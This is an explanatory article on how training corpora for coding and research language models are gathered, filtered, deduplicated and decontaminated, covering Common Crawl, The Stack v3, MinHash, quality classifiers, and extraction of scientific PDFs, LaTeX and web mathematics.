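# How training data for coding and research models differs from general web text, and what the difference does to their abilities

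## How training data is gathered, filtered and used

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and research groups train these models on very large collections of text from ordinary web pages, as well as source code, scientific papers, mathematics and records of technical work. Models trained on enough technical material now write software and carry out parts of scientific research, and there is a good deal of evidence about how much of that ability comes from the material.

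Most leading coding and research systems are general models trained on a large share of technical material, rather than on code or science alone. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI built Beam, released in November 2026, specifically for coding, reasoning and long tasks with tools, yet about two fifths of its pretraining tokens came from general web pages. The main practical questions are therefore how much of each material a model gets, at which stage, and after what cleaning.

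### Tokens, prediction and loss

A model reads text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numerical values) to make that token slightly more probable. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) point out in *The FineWeb Datasets* that almost any text-based task can be written as a passage for the model to continue. For example, a sentence followed by "translated to French is" amounts to a request for a translation.

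The standard measure of success is the loss. For a single token, it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens. With the vocabulary used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), a model that guesses blindly has roughly one chance in 49,000 of picking the right token, which gives a loss of about 10.8. The best model in one set of the paper's small experiments reached 3.37, equivalent to choosing among 29 equally likely tokens. Loss depends on the text being predicted, and a model can predict code well and poetry badly.

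### The stages of training

Models are trained in stages, with different data in each. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for the Allen Institute for AI's open model family of the same name. The pretraining stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from general web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs, public code and mathematical pages. Pretraining needs so much text that a small source has little effect, however good it is, so the team saved small sources for later stages.

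The team then mid-trained the model on 100 billion tokens, combining its better web pages, PDFs and code with a large amount of synthetic data: mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. It had kept such exercises out of pretraining, partly because they disproportionately affect test scores and would have made other data sources harder to compare. A short further stage used long documents to adapt the model to long inputs.

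Fine-tuning then uses much less data, made up of example requests with good responses and often pairs of better and worse responses. For reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the developer supplies problems and a way to check answers, and the model generates the attempts. Beam produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks of this training.

The boundaries between the training stages have blurred. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, trained a small model on eight trillion tokens. The first six trillion contained no dedicated question-and-answer data, but its share was 30% in the next trillion and 70% in the last. Such a base model has been trained only to predict the next token, but a good part of its training text is questions paired with answers. This matters for any claim about what a model learned from "raw" text.

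### What Common Crawl holds and leaves out

Most web text used for training comes from Common Crawl, an archive that a small American nonprofit has collected since 2008. Baack (2024) interviewed its staff for *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* and found that they avoid curation on principle. They leave hate speech in, for example, because some researchers want to study it. The archive is also far from complete. Its crawler prioritises domains that many other sites link to, its coverage leans heavily towards English, and a growing number of sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block it from most or all of their pages.

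Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) note in *Common Corpus* that pipelines built on general web crawls mostly keep HTML pages, so they include the abstract of a scientific paper but miss the PDF that contains its argument.

The crawled text is repetitive and messy. *CuraWeb* (2026) started from 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion left after removing exact copies. When Mohri and colleagues applied an English-language filter to a sample of the archive, 28% of the tokens survived. Only half survived a rule that requires just two occurrences of very common English words such as "the" and "of".

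### One page's way through the pipeline

Suppose someone posts a tutorial on sorting lists in Python, and follow it through the Olmo 3 pipeline.

The crawler saves each page as HTML, and software must then extract the text. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but it keeps a lot of menus and boilerplate. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared models that differed only in how their training text had been extracted. Training on the ready-made text gave an average score of 20.7 across 22 tests, and training on text extracted with the program Resiliparse gave 24.1, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

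Next, the pipeline applies rules to remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are very short or very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat themselves, or contain common spam phrases. A small classifier then identifies the language of the remaining pages, and the pipeline keeps only those in English. These steps cut Olmo 3's pool from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.

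A Python tutorial could easily fail the standard rules for filtering web pages, because code is full of symbols, short lines and repetition. C4, an early and influential web corpus, dropped every page that contained a curly bracket. Reflection AI tested a standard set of rules on the technical web pages in its final mixture and found that they would have removed 80–88% of the tokens. It therefore sorts pages into mathematics, code, STEM (science and engineering) and everything else first, then filters each group by its own rules.

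Web text and technical text overlap. Of the 111 trillion tokens that Reflection AI sorted, before removing near-copies, about 10 trillion fell into the three technical groups. Its code corpus includes web pages about code as well as source files, and the mathematical pages in Olmo 3 are also a subset of Common Crawl. Technical and web corpora therefore differ partly because people sorted and cleaned the same crawl differently.

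If the rules don't remove the tutorial, the pipeline checks for copies of it. Removing exact duplicates cut Olmo 3's pool to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates cut it to 9.8 billion. A final step removed long repeated passages, such as footers, and left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of the original number.

Classifiers then assign the page one of 24 topics and a quality score, which places it in one of 20 tiers within its topic. The topic and tier together determine the page's sampling weight, or how often it appears in training. In the example from Ettinger and colleagues, the lowest 40% of pages never appear and the top 5% appear seven times. The team set the topic weights by training many tiny models on different mixtures of topics and using the results to predict which mixture would work best. That mixture had a far larger share of science and software than the web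 does.

### How MinHash estimates overlap

Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies because comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too much computation. The usual solution is MinHash, a method from 1997 that *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) applied to corpora for language models. The settings below come from *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali web pages.

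1. Cut each document into overlapping runs of three words, called shingles. "Run the tests before you merge" gives four shingles. "Run the tests before you push" also gives four, and three of them are the same.
2. Define the overlap as the number of shared shingles divided by the number of different shingles in the two documents together. Here that is 3/5, or 0.6. This ratio is the Jaccard similarity, *J*.
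3. Apply a hash function, which turns each shingle into a fixed but random-looking number, and keep only the smallest number from each document.
4. Compare the two minima. Each of the five different shingles is equally likely to have the smallest number of all. The minima agree if that shingle is one of the three shared ones, so they agree with probability 3/5, which is exactly *J*.
5. Repeat with 64 hash functions. The fraction of agreements estimates *J*, with a standard error of √(*J*(1−*J*)/64), or about 0.06 at most.

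The method has now reduced each document to 64 numbers. To avoid comparing every pair of documents, it splits the numbers into 16 bands of four and keeps only pairs that match on all four numbers in at least one band. A pair with similarity *s* is kept with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶, which is 2.5% for a similarity of 0.2, 64% for 0.5 and more than 99.9% for 0.8. An exact comparison of the remaining pairs then removes the false positives.

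Removing more duplicates does not always improve training data. Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 crawls in their collection together and saw little benefit. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse training material than the nine tenths removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Text that recurs in later crawls tends to be worth keeping, so the Olmo 3 team treats the number of copies as a weak sign of quality. It still removes the copies, then repeats text that its classifier scores highly.

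### Classifiers that look for good pages

Rule-based filters can remove spam, but they cannot separate good explanations from dull pages. OpenAI used a classifier to select web pages for GPT-3 in 2020. In 2024, two open projects published this method along with their data and measurements, and web corpora changed quickly afterwards.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to imitate the scores, ran it over the 15 trillion tokens of their FineWeb corpus, and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. They then trained two models of the same size, one on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for the FineWeb model.

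DCLM used an even simpler classifier and kept the top 10% of pages. The choice of examples of good text made a large difference. The average test score was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the example, compared with 41.0 with answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Li and colleagues also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for choosing training data. Their models did less well on code and mathematics, which they attributed to their focus on general language.

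Recent open corpora still use classifiers, but more often to rank pages than to accept or reject them. Olmo 3, for example, sorts pages into tiers. Developers have also begun to replace the 2024 classifiers. Reflection AI trained its own, and in test runs on English web pages, training with DCLM's classifier took 1.35 times as much computation to reach the same loss.

Mohri and colleagues dispute the premise that training data should be filtered. They took a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it, and trained models of increasing size on each for as long as it helped. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the filtered versions, given enough passes over the data. The result looks solid for the loss on general prose, which is what they mainly measured,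 but it applies when computation is nearly unlimited. They estimate that the full archive might overtake a filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 300,000 times the computation used to pretrain Beam, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, so for now developers still have to choose what to leave out.

### Four things that "quality" can mean

In most of these pipelines, "quality" means resemblance to whatever examples the classifier learned from. The word runs together at least four properties:

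- correctness, or whether the statements are true;
- density, or how much information each token carries;
- clarity, or whether the text sets out its steps so that a reader can follow them;
- checkability, or whether a machine can decide if a claim holds, for instance by running a program or passing a proof to a proof checker.

Training text can be correct, clear, dense or easy to check without being all four. A school lesson on fractions is correct and clear but contains little information. A research paper is dense and usually skips steps its readers can fill in. A confident forum answer may be clear but wrong. An unreadable program can pass all its tests, and a program with a bug is as easy to check as a correct one.

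Classifiers for web text have mostly selected for clarity. Penedo and colleagues told the scoring model for FineWeb-Edu to focus on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, though the dataset still covered academic and programming text better than FineWeb did. Accuracy has had less attention. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), DCLM assesses neither factual accuracy nor quality of expression. Some newer pipelines score these properties separately. The one behind *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) scores every web page for accuracy, coherence and density, among other things.

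Technical text tends to be dense and checkable but unclear, and developers now try to make it clearer by rewriting it. Qin and colleagues had language models expand scientific papers to spell out the reasoning that experts leave implicit. Rewriting can introduce errors, which tests can catch in code but not in an essay on the causes of a war. When Reflection AI generates programming problems for mid-training, it runs the solutions against tests wherever tests exist. Where it has only reference solutions, it builds tests from the cases on which several solutions agree, then confirms that these tests reject solutions known to be wrong.

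## What public code collections contain

Most of the source code used to train models comes from GitHub, a website where developers store and share software projects. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change to them. Each recorded change is called a commit.

The largest open collection of this code is The Stack v3, which the AI company Hugging Face released in July 2026. The leading AI companies do not publish their own collections, so most of what outsiders know about code data comes from The Stack and from researchers who have examined it.

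### How The Stack v3 shrinks from 114 terabytes to 16

Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* (2026) covers 224 million repositories and 113.7 terabytes of text in 770 programming and markup languages. The crawler took a single snapshot of each repository and finished on 7 August 2025. The repositories list 43.9 billion files, but the collection includes the text of only 15.6 billion. It leaves out 13.5 billion that were images and other binary files, files over 5 megabytes, or links, and 14.8 billion text files, such as data files, whose language the detection software did not recognise.

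From this, Hugging Face made a training set of 15.9 terabytes, or about 4.9 trillion tokens, in 713 languages.

Both versions leave out code whose licence restricts reuse. A program called ScanCode looks for licences in files with names like LICENSE or README, and the pipeline applies any that it finds to everything in the same folder and its subfolders. The pipeline excludes code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived software to carry the same terms, but keeps files with permissive licences or no licence. The unlicensed files are legally doubtful because, as Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) point out in *Cracks in The Stack*, copyright law treats code without a licence as "all rights reserved".

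The pipeline then uses MinHash, with an overlap threshold of 0.7, to find groups of near-duplicate files. From each group, it keeps the file whose repository has the most stars (GitHub's version of likes). This step reduces the collection from 113.7 to 99.3 terabytes.

Rules about the form of a file make by far the largest cut, reducing the data from 99.3 terabytes to 15.9. They drop files in which fewer than a quarter of the characters are letters, files with more than 100,000 lines, files with long blocks of encoded data, and files marked near the top as generated by a program. For most languages, they also drop files with very long lines. They keep an HTML page only if its visible text is at least 100 characters long and makes up at least a fifth of the file. Hugging Face also caps the total amount of HTML, XML, JSON and JavaScript.

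The caps matter because a lot of the "code" in a crawl of GitHub is web page layout. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists 6.5 terabytes of near-deduplicated files in 32 popular languages. HTML made up 2.4 terabytes of that, ten times as much as Python. Filtering and caps reduced HTML to 0.1 terabytes, while Python lost less than a fifth of its volume.

None of these rules tests whether a program works. A function that returns the wrong answer passes as easily as a correct one.

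Finally, a model called StarPII scans for names, email addresses, passwords, access keys and IP addresses, and the pipeline replaces those it finds with placeholders. Hugging Face warns that the process will miss some. The full collection has not been redacted this way, so it may contain passwords and keys that developers published by mistake.

### What changed between versions

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
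|---|---|---|---|
| Latest code | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Source | GitHub | Software Heritage archive | GitHub |
| Full collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training set | about 200 billion tokens | about 550 billion tokens | about 4.9 trillion tokens |
| Languages | 358 | 618 | 713 |
| Files without a licence | left out | kept | kept |

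Many files on GitHub are copies of other files. The crawler for the first version of *The Stack* downloaded 51.76 billion files, of which only 5.28 billion were distinct, according to a description of the dataset. *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, found that removing near-copies as well as exact copies was important for good results on tests in which a model writes code from a description.

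Version 2 listed the identifiers of files from Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive of source code, but did not include their text. Users need an agreement with the archive to download in bulk, according to Hugging Face's *The Stack v2*. Version 3 includes the text and groups it by repository.

The training set grew about ninefold between versions 2 and 3, but not all of the growth is new code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that a bug removed more files from version 2 than its makers intended. That probably helps explain why near-deduplication removed half of version 2 and only an eighth of version 3. The size of the version 2 training set is also uncertain. Lozhkov and colleagues counted 775 billion tokens of source code in their largest version 2 training set, which would make the growth about sixfold.

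Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions directly in *UltraData-Code*. They trained copies of a model with about a billion parameters on 10 billion more tokens from each version. The copy trained on version 2 solved 17.8% of a set of short Python problems, and the copy trained on version 3 solved 25.4%.

### Discussion, documentation and history are missing

Version 3 contains little besides source files and notebooks (documents that mix code with notes). It does not include issues (bug reports and requests that people file against a project), pull requests (proposed changes that others review), separately collected documentation, or the history of each repository. It also has no private code, which some developers buy.

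Version 2 came with several of these. StarCoder2, the family of open models trained on it, learned from up to 913 billion distinct tokens. These included 20 billion from pull requests, 11 billion from issues, 10 billion from questions and answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, and 1.6 billion from documentation. These sources are small because most of the raw material was unusable. Lozhkov and colleagues began with about 300 million pull requests. They removed those that bots had opened, those that nobody had approved or merged, and those with uninformative titles, among others, and then sampled from the rest, which left 3.3 million of manageable length.

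The omissions matter because a finished source file rarely includes the reasons behind the code, such as which bug a strange-looking line fixes or which simpler design the reviewers rejected.

### Many repositories are small and unused

The training set's 173 million repositories average about 28,000 tokens each. The ten in the dataset's online preview include a calculator, two personal portfolio sites, a practice navigation bar, a music survey, a self-described "elementary level" cryptocurrency and the exercises from a weekend training course. Seven of the ten have five commits or fewer. This sample is too small to prove much, but larger ones show a similar pattern.

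Jahanshahi and Mockus looked up the 583 million files of The Stack v2 in World of Code, a database that tracks files across nearly all public repositories. They found that 58% of the files had never been changed. They suggest that most of these saw little or no use, because heavily used code is rarely free of errors when first written. They did not test this inference, and some short files need no changes, but many of the unchanged files are probably exercises and abandoned projects.

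Tu and colleagues sorted Python files from their own crawl of GitHub by main purpose. Tools, a broad class that includes utilities, examples and reusable components, made up 52.8% of the files. Only 3.7% of the files, containing 1.7% of the tokens, mainly implemented an algorithm or a core data structure. A model trained on unselected Python is therefore trained on plenty of code that connects existing libraries and little that works out a solution to a problem.

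### Using models to choose and rewrite code

One way to filter public code is to have a language model judge each file. ByteDance did this for *Seed-Coder* (2025), a family of open coding models. It first removed duplicates and files with syntax errors, which cut the raw GitHub data by about 98%. An existing language model then scored 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. ByteDance trained a smaller model to predict these scores, ran it on all the remaining files, and dropped the lowest-scoring tenth, leaving about a trillion tokens.

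One of ByteDance's examples of the problem is a short Python function that describes the weather. It has a clear name, a tidy structure and a comment listing what it should print at each temperature. But it prints "Freezing" only if the temperature is both below 0 and above 1, which is impossible, and it labels 15 degrees "Very Cold" where the comment lists "Cold". A rule that favors comments and tidy layout would keep this file. A model that reads the code might catch the errors, but only one of ByteDance's four criteria, reusability, covers logical errors, and the other three concern presentation.

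Tu and colleagues instead selected files with explicit problem-solving logic that a reader can follow without opening the rest of the project. A language model labelled 50,000 files in each of 11 languages, and small classifiers extended the labels to the whole corpus. The selection kept about 12% of files, or 400 billion tokens.

In a second stage, a language model rewrote each file that mainly implemented an algorithm as a self-contained programming exercise with a task, an analysis, a solution and some tests. This produced another 150 billion tokens.

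Tu and colleagues then trained their small model on 10 billion tokens of Python from each source. The model solved 25.2% of the short Python problems when trained on unselected files and 43.1% when trained on selected files. Replacing half of the selected files with exercises raised the score to 46.4%. Applying the same selection to the Python in The Stack v3 raised the score from 29.0% to 41.9%. Selecting only by a general quality score similar to ByteDance's gave 24.0%, which was no improvement over unselected files. However, 92% of the Python files passed that threshold, so this selection hardly changed the data.

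These gains are large for such a small change in training, but they come from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of problems whose solutions are short, self-contained functions. The selection favours this kind of code, and the exercises imitate it. The results don't show that the same data would help a model navigate a large project, and the discarded files may be more useful for that.

### Copies that near-deduplication misses

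MinHash compares the words of two files, so renaming variables can hide a copy. *SWHForest* (Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues, 2026) compares structure instead. It parsed 52.1 million files from an educational subset of version 2 and reduced each function or class to the shape of its syntax, without names or values. A function that returns a point's *x* coordinate then looks the same as one that returns its *y* coordinate.

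In Java, 33.8% of nontrivial definitions had a shape that occurred more than 100 times, compared with 24.9% in PHP and 4.4% in C. Most of these were routine code for creating objects or for reading and setting their values. In a sample of Python and JavaScript, 73% of the repeated definitions differed from the others in names or values, and most of those overlapped too little for MinHash to group them.

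The same method found likely benchmark solutions. Developers usually decontaminate their data (remove test questions and their solutions) by searching for matching text. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed files containing the descriptions or solutions of HumanEval and MBPP problems, ignoring differences in spacing. Pennino and colleagues searched by the shape of the code and found matches for 15 of 164 HumanEval solutions and 227 of 496 MBPP solutions. When they checked by hand, 10 of the 15 HumanEval matches and 39 of 50 sampled MBPP matches did the same thing as the official solution.

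This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone copied the tests, because many MBPP problems are so simple that thousands of programmers must have written the same function independently. Either way, a high score on these problems is weak evidence that a model can solve new ones.

### Outdated code and known vulnerabilities

A snapshot also contains old copies of files that someone has since repaired elsewhere. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 17% of the files in version 2 had a newer version in some public repository. For about one in six of those files, the message attached to the change contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". They read 20 of these messages and judged that 17 clearly described bug fixes. Half of the updates dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the dataset appeared.

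Some of the fixes closed known security holes. Even in the most heavily cleaned subset, 19,944 files had a later version that repaired a vulnerability in the public CVE register, and the repairs covered 6,947 different vulnerabilities. That is about 1 in 4,400 of the subset's 87 million files. The count is a minimum because the method only finds repairs whose commit message gives the CVE number. The study did not involve training a model, so it doesn't show how often a model reproduces these flaws.

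Copying also makes it harder to tell which licence applies to a file. When a file appears in several projects, the earliest one is probably its source, but The Stack had recorded a different project in two thirds of such cases. About 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of version 2, seem to come from projects with restrictive licences.

### A repository's history is mostly repetition

Some developers now train on the history of repositories as well as on snapshots, so that models learn how code changes. ByteDance collected 74 million commits from 140,000 well-maintained repositories and turned them into about 100 billion tokens of training text.

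In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) measured what Git histories contain, mainly in 306 randomly chosen public repositories in eight languages, each with at least 200 commits and ten stars. If a corpus included every version of every file, the typical repository would contribute the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. For 25 large, long-lived projects, the figure was 89.

A commit usually changes only a few lines, so around nine tenths of a changed file already existed. Exact deduplication removes almost nothing, since every version differs slightly from the last. MinHash, which finds near-duplicates, removes much more. Chopra ran a widely used deduplication script, released by the project behind versions 1 and 2 of The Stack, on all the file versions and found that it left about two copies' worth of text.

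But the script keeps whichever version it reads first. In Chopra's test, where the order was unrelated to dates, the current version survived for only 52% of files in the random sample and 40% in the large projects. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest beforehand raised both figures to 94% and barely enlarged the corpus.

This finding describes what would happen if a team applied the usual tool to a full history, and Chopra knows of no published dataset that was built this way. The Stack v3 has only one snapshot of each repository, so the finding doesn't mean that half of its files are out of date. The collection can still keep an old copy of a file from one project and discard a newer copy from another.

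### What this means for SWE-bench scores

SWE-bench is a popular test of software repair, built from 2,294 real issues in 12 Python projects. The model receives an issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, and must write a change that solves it. The project's developers have already published a solution, which stays in the project's code as later work builds on it.

Chopra took the lines each official fix added and searched for them in later versions of the same files. The typical fix appeared in 18 later versions on the project's main line of development, and in 24 when the search included other branches. Deleting the one file that exactly matches the official solution would leave all of these later versions in place. Near-deduplication reduces the number of copies, but it always keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates, and the newest version usually contains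 the fix.

A model trained on these histories may therefore have seen the answers many times before it is tested. Its SWE-bench score would then reflect both skill and memory, in proportions that can't be determined from the score alone. Comparisons between models are also less reliable if one developer removed the fixes and another didn't. Chopra did not measure how much this raises scores, but cites earlier work that gives some reason to think the effect is real. Given only an issue's description, models can name the files involved more often for SWE-bench issues than for issues outside the test.

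Snapshots reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the current version of a project normally includes its past fixes. The published steps for The Stack v3 don't include decontamination, so whoever trains on it has to do it. The reliable method is to search every version that will enter the corpus for the lines of each fix. Blocking the 12 projects by name misses copies of them in other repositories. Using only code from before each fix also works, but the data is older. Issues filed after a model's training data ends are better evidence of its ability than SWE-bench.

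### Malware, rare languages and code written by AI

Scanners have found little malicious code in these collections. Before one release of version 1, volunteers removed 654 files that a scanner had marked as unsafe, according to *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an earlier model. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues ran antivirus software over 654 million files and removed 59,442, or 0.009%. Such scanners recognise known malware, so new or well-disguised malicious code could get through. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the steps for version 3 and warns that malicious files may remain.

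Coverage of programming languages is uneven. In version 2, a subset built around 17 widely used languages contained 525 billion tokens, and including some 600 others added only about 250 billion. Lozhkov and colleagues cut Java and JavaScript back to 200 gigabytes each in the training data, but Julia, a language for scientific computing, still had only 1.8 gigabytes. Licences add to the imbalance because permissive ones are less common in some languages than in others. Version 3 has more of everything, but AINews (2026) reports uneven growth, with increases of 15 times for C++, 7 times for Rust and just under 5 times for Python.

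A crawl that ended in August 2025 must also include a lot of code that AI models wrote or helped to write. How much is unclear, and Hugging Face gives no figure. Jahanshahi and Mockus quote GitHub's 2023 statement that its assistant, Copilot, was behind 46% of a developer's code on average. That figure can only describe Copilot users, and it is a poor guide to public code two years later, when the tools were much better and more common.

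The filters described above would not remove this code, because machine-written code tends to be tidy and the rules in version 3 check only a file's form and whether it is labeled as generated. The dataset records dates for files and repositories, so researchers could compare code from before and after the assistants became common, and train models on each.

### How code differs from web prose

Web text also contains duplicates, errors, private details and machine-written pages, but code has three properties that ordinary prose lacks.

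A parser can reject a code file with broken syntax, as ByteDance's pipeline does, and running tests can show that a function gives the right answers. Most collections make little use of such tests, because a file taken out of its project often won't run without particular libraries, settings or data. When Lozhkov and colleagues wanted programs they could compile (translate into a lower-level form), they mostly used accepted solutions to programming puzzles, since earlier attempts to compile ordinary repository code had often failed.

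Files in a code repository also depend on one another. A line of code may call a function whose meaning is only clear from another file, whereas a reader can usually follow a web article without opening its links. The first StarCoder model was trained on random files placed one after another. StarCoder2 was trained on files grouped by repository, though in random order within each group, and version 3 of The Stack uses the whole repository as its basic unit.

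Finally, developers record their changes. A commit pairs the exact lines that changed with a message about why, whereas a web archive may hold several versions of a page but seldom the author's reason for editing it. ByteDance turned commits into a training task in which the model receives the message, the project's layout and a few relevant files from before the change, then predicts which files the developer edited and what the edits were.

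## What scientific and mathematical collections contain

Open scientific text is much scarcer than public code. S2ORC, a standard collection of full papers, has about 74 billion tokens of English, compared with 4.9 trillion tokens in the training set of The Stack v3. Scientific text is also harder to process. Source code is already plain text, but papers come as PDFs, LaTeX files or web pages, and software often loses their formulas and tables when converting them.

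### The main sources

S2ORC belongs to Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, and combines papers from hundreds of publishers and archives. The May 2026 release contained 15.7 million papers, according to Verdi, Dalsgaard and Sinatra (2026), in *Large-scale dataset of automatically classified rhetorical sections in scientific papers*. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, estimated that a slightly earlier release had 74.2 billion tokens in the bodies of English papers published from 2000 to 2025. They also estimated 9.4 billion tokens in abstracts from the wider Semantic Scholar database and 18.6 billion in US patent applications. FineWeb-Edu, the corpus of educational web pages, had by then grown to 1,640 billion tokens, though it can contain the same page several times.

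Researchers post papers on arXiv, usually before peer review. According to its spinout FAQ, arXiv hosts over three million articles and receives an average of 24,000 new submissions a month, with recent months often above 30,000. PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical papers, holds 11.8 million articles but does not permit developers to text-mine all of them. Its *PMC Open Access Subset* contains the articles with Creative Commons or similar licences. These collections overlap heavily, so adding up their sizes would count many papers more than once.

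Two other sources are larger but only partly scientific. *Institutional Books* contains 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, totaling 242 billion tokens in about 250 languages. FinePDFs, a collection of PDFs from Common Crawl, has 475 million documents and about 3 trillion tokens, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a model trained on its Italian portion. Much of FinePDFs is legal and technical material.

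Question-and-answer sites mostly enter training corpora through web crawls. They supply a large part of the mathematical web text described below.

### How PDFs lose formulas, tables and whole chapters

A PDF records where each character sits on the page. It usually doesn't record which characters form a sentence, a formula or a table row, so software has to work that out. Most recent papers contain their characters as text, but scanned pages are images and need optical character recognition (OCR) first.

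In *SciLaD*, Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) converted 31 million PDFs of open-access papers, totaling more than 500 million pages. They used Grobid, which extracts the text already in a PDF and handles about 120 pages a second. A model that reads images of pages would probably have recovered more formulas, but one such model, Nougat, takes about three seconds per page. Because the quality of equations and tables varied with how each PDF was made, they dropped all formulas and table contents from the training text. They kept the captions, so the corpus may include the title of a table of survival rates but none of the rates.

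Some developers now use slower extraction methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports running newer page-reading models over tens of millions of PDFs to recover formulas and tables.

Common Crawl also keeps only the first part of a very large file, and a truncated PDF often won't open because its index is at the end. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (2026) reports that the old size limit truncated 23% of PDFs, but those files held 63% of the tokens, and two ordinary parsers could recover at most 11.4% of that text. About 30% is still at risk under a newer limit of 5 megabytes. The makers of FinePDFs went back to the original websites and recovered just over half of the truncated files. Theses and textbooks, which tend to be long, are probably among the documents most often missing.

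Scanned books need more repair because OCR output includes page numbers, running headers and words split at the ends of lines. *Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that removes repeated scans of a page, rejoins split words and deletes headers and page numbers. It then marks indexes, title pages and similar matter so that users can drop them. The pipeline does not correct individual recognition errors, so a misread digit in a table of measurements stays wrong.

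### How LaTeX loses meaning

Most arXiv authors in mathematics and physics write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which formulas are written as ordinary text. The square of *x*, for example, is `x^2`. Training on the LaTeX files avoids the guesswork of extracting formulas from PDFs, but it causes other problems, which Gupta (2026) documented while training a small model on raw arXiv files.

Many papers consist of several files, with a main file that loads the others in order. Gupta extracted and joined every LaTeX file in a paper's archive, which can put sections in the wrong order. Some archives were corrupt and yielded nothing. The language filter also rejected a few English papers because they contained so much notation.

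Macros cause a subtler loss. An author who often writes expected values might define `\E` as shorthand, perhaps in a separate style file. If the pipeline leaves that file out, the formulas contain an undefined symbol, which another author may use for an electric field. One remedy is LaTeXML, a program that determines what each macro stands for by imitating the typesetting software. Foppiano and colleagues used it to convert 1.26 million of about 2 million papers that had LaTeX sources.

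### Why web crawls lose formulas

Most formulas on the web depend on a script called MathJax. The author types LaTeX between markers such as dollar signs, and the script draws the formula when the page opens in a browser. Common Crawl saves the page without running the script. Other sites use images or a markup language called MathML.

General extraction software often drops mathematical notation as clutter. A sentence such as "Since *b*² − 4*ac* is negative, the equation has no real roots" can become "Since is negative, the equation has no real roots". The damaged sentence still looks like English, so a filter for fluent prose might well keep it.

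Google's Minerva was an early attempt to preserve mathematical notation in training data. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, collected 17.5 billion tokens from web pages that used MathJax, with the notation intact, and added 21 billion tokens from arXiv. Google did not release the data.

In *OpenWebMath*, Paster, Dos Santos and colleagues (2023) set out to build an open equivalent of Minerva's mathematical web data from Common Crawl. When they applied Minerva's extraction rules, they found far fewer formulas than they expected. They suspect that Google had copies of the pages saved after MathJax, a script that displays formulas, had run. Their own software checked each page for signs of MathJax, used its settings to identify the markers around formulas, and treated everything between those markers as LaTeX. It also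 recovered formulas from the web addresses and descriptions of images. From more than 200 billion documents, they kept 6.3 million, containing 14.7 billion tokens.

### Nemotron-CC-Math, step by step

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC-Math (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025) is about nine times as large, at 133 billion tokens. Less than 1% of Common Crawl is mathematical, and a classifier that runs over the whole archive must be fast and therefore crude. The team therefore took the addresses of pages that earlier projects had already selected, including OpenWebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, and fetched the original HTML of 229.5 million pages from crawls between 2014 and 2024.

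The team next converted the pages to plain text with Lynx, a text-only browser. Lynx follows the page's layout, so it preserves equations and code indentation, but it also keeps menus and footers. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, then removed the clutter, rewrote all formulas as LaTeX and corrected typing errors. A classifier from FineMath scored each page from 1 to 5, favoring clear reasoning at middle- and high-school level. The team kept pages that scored 3 or more, then removed near-duplicates and pages that closely resembled test questions.

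One example is a blog post that explains a fast way to multiply matrices made up mostly of zeros and gives the code in Java. The OpenWebMath version includes the explanation but not the code. The version in MegaMath-Pro, a part of MegaMath that a language model rewrote, also omits the code and adds a multiple-choice question. The Nvidia version keeps the code and converts the example matrices to LaTeX.

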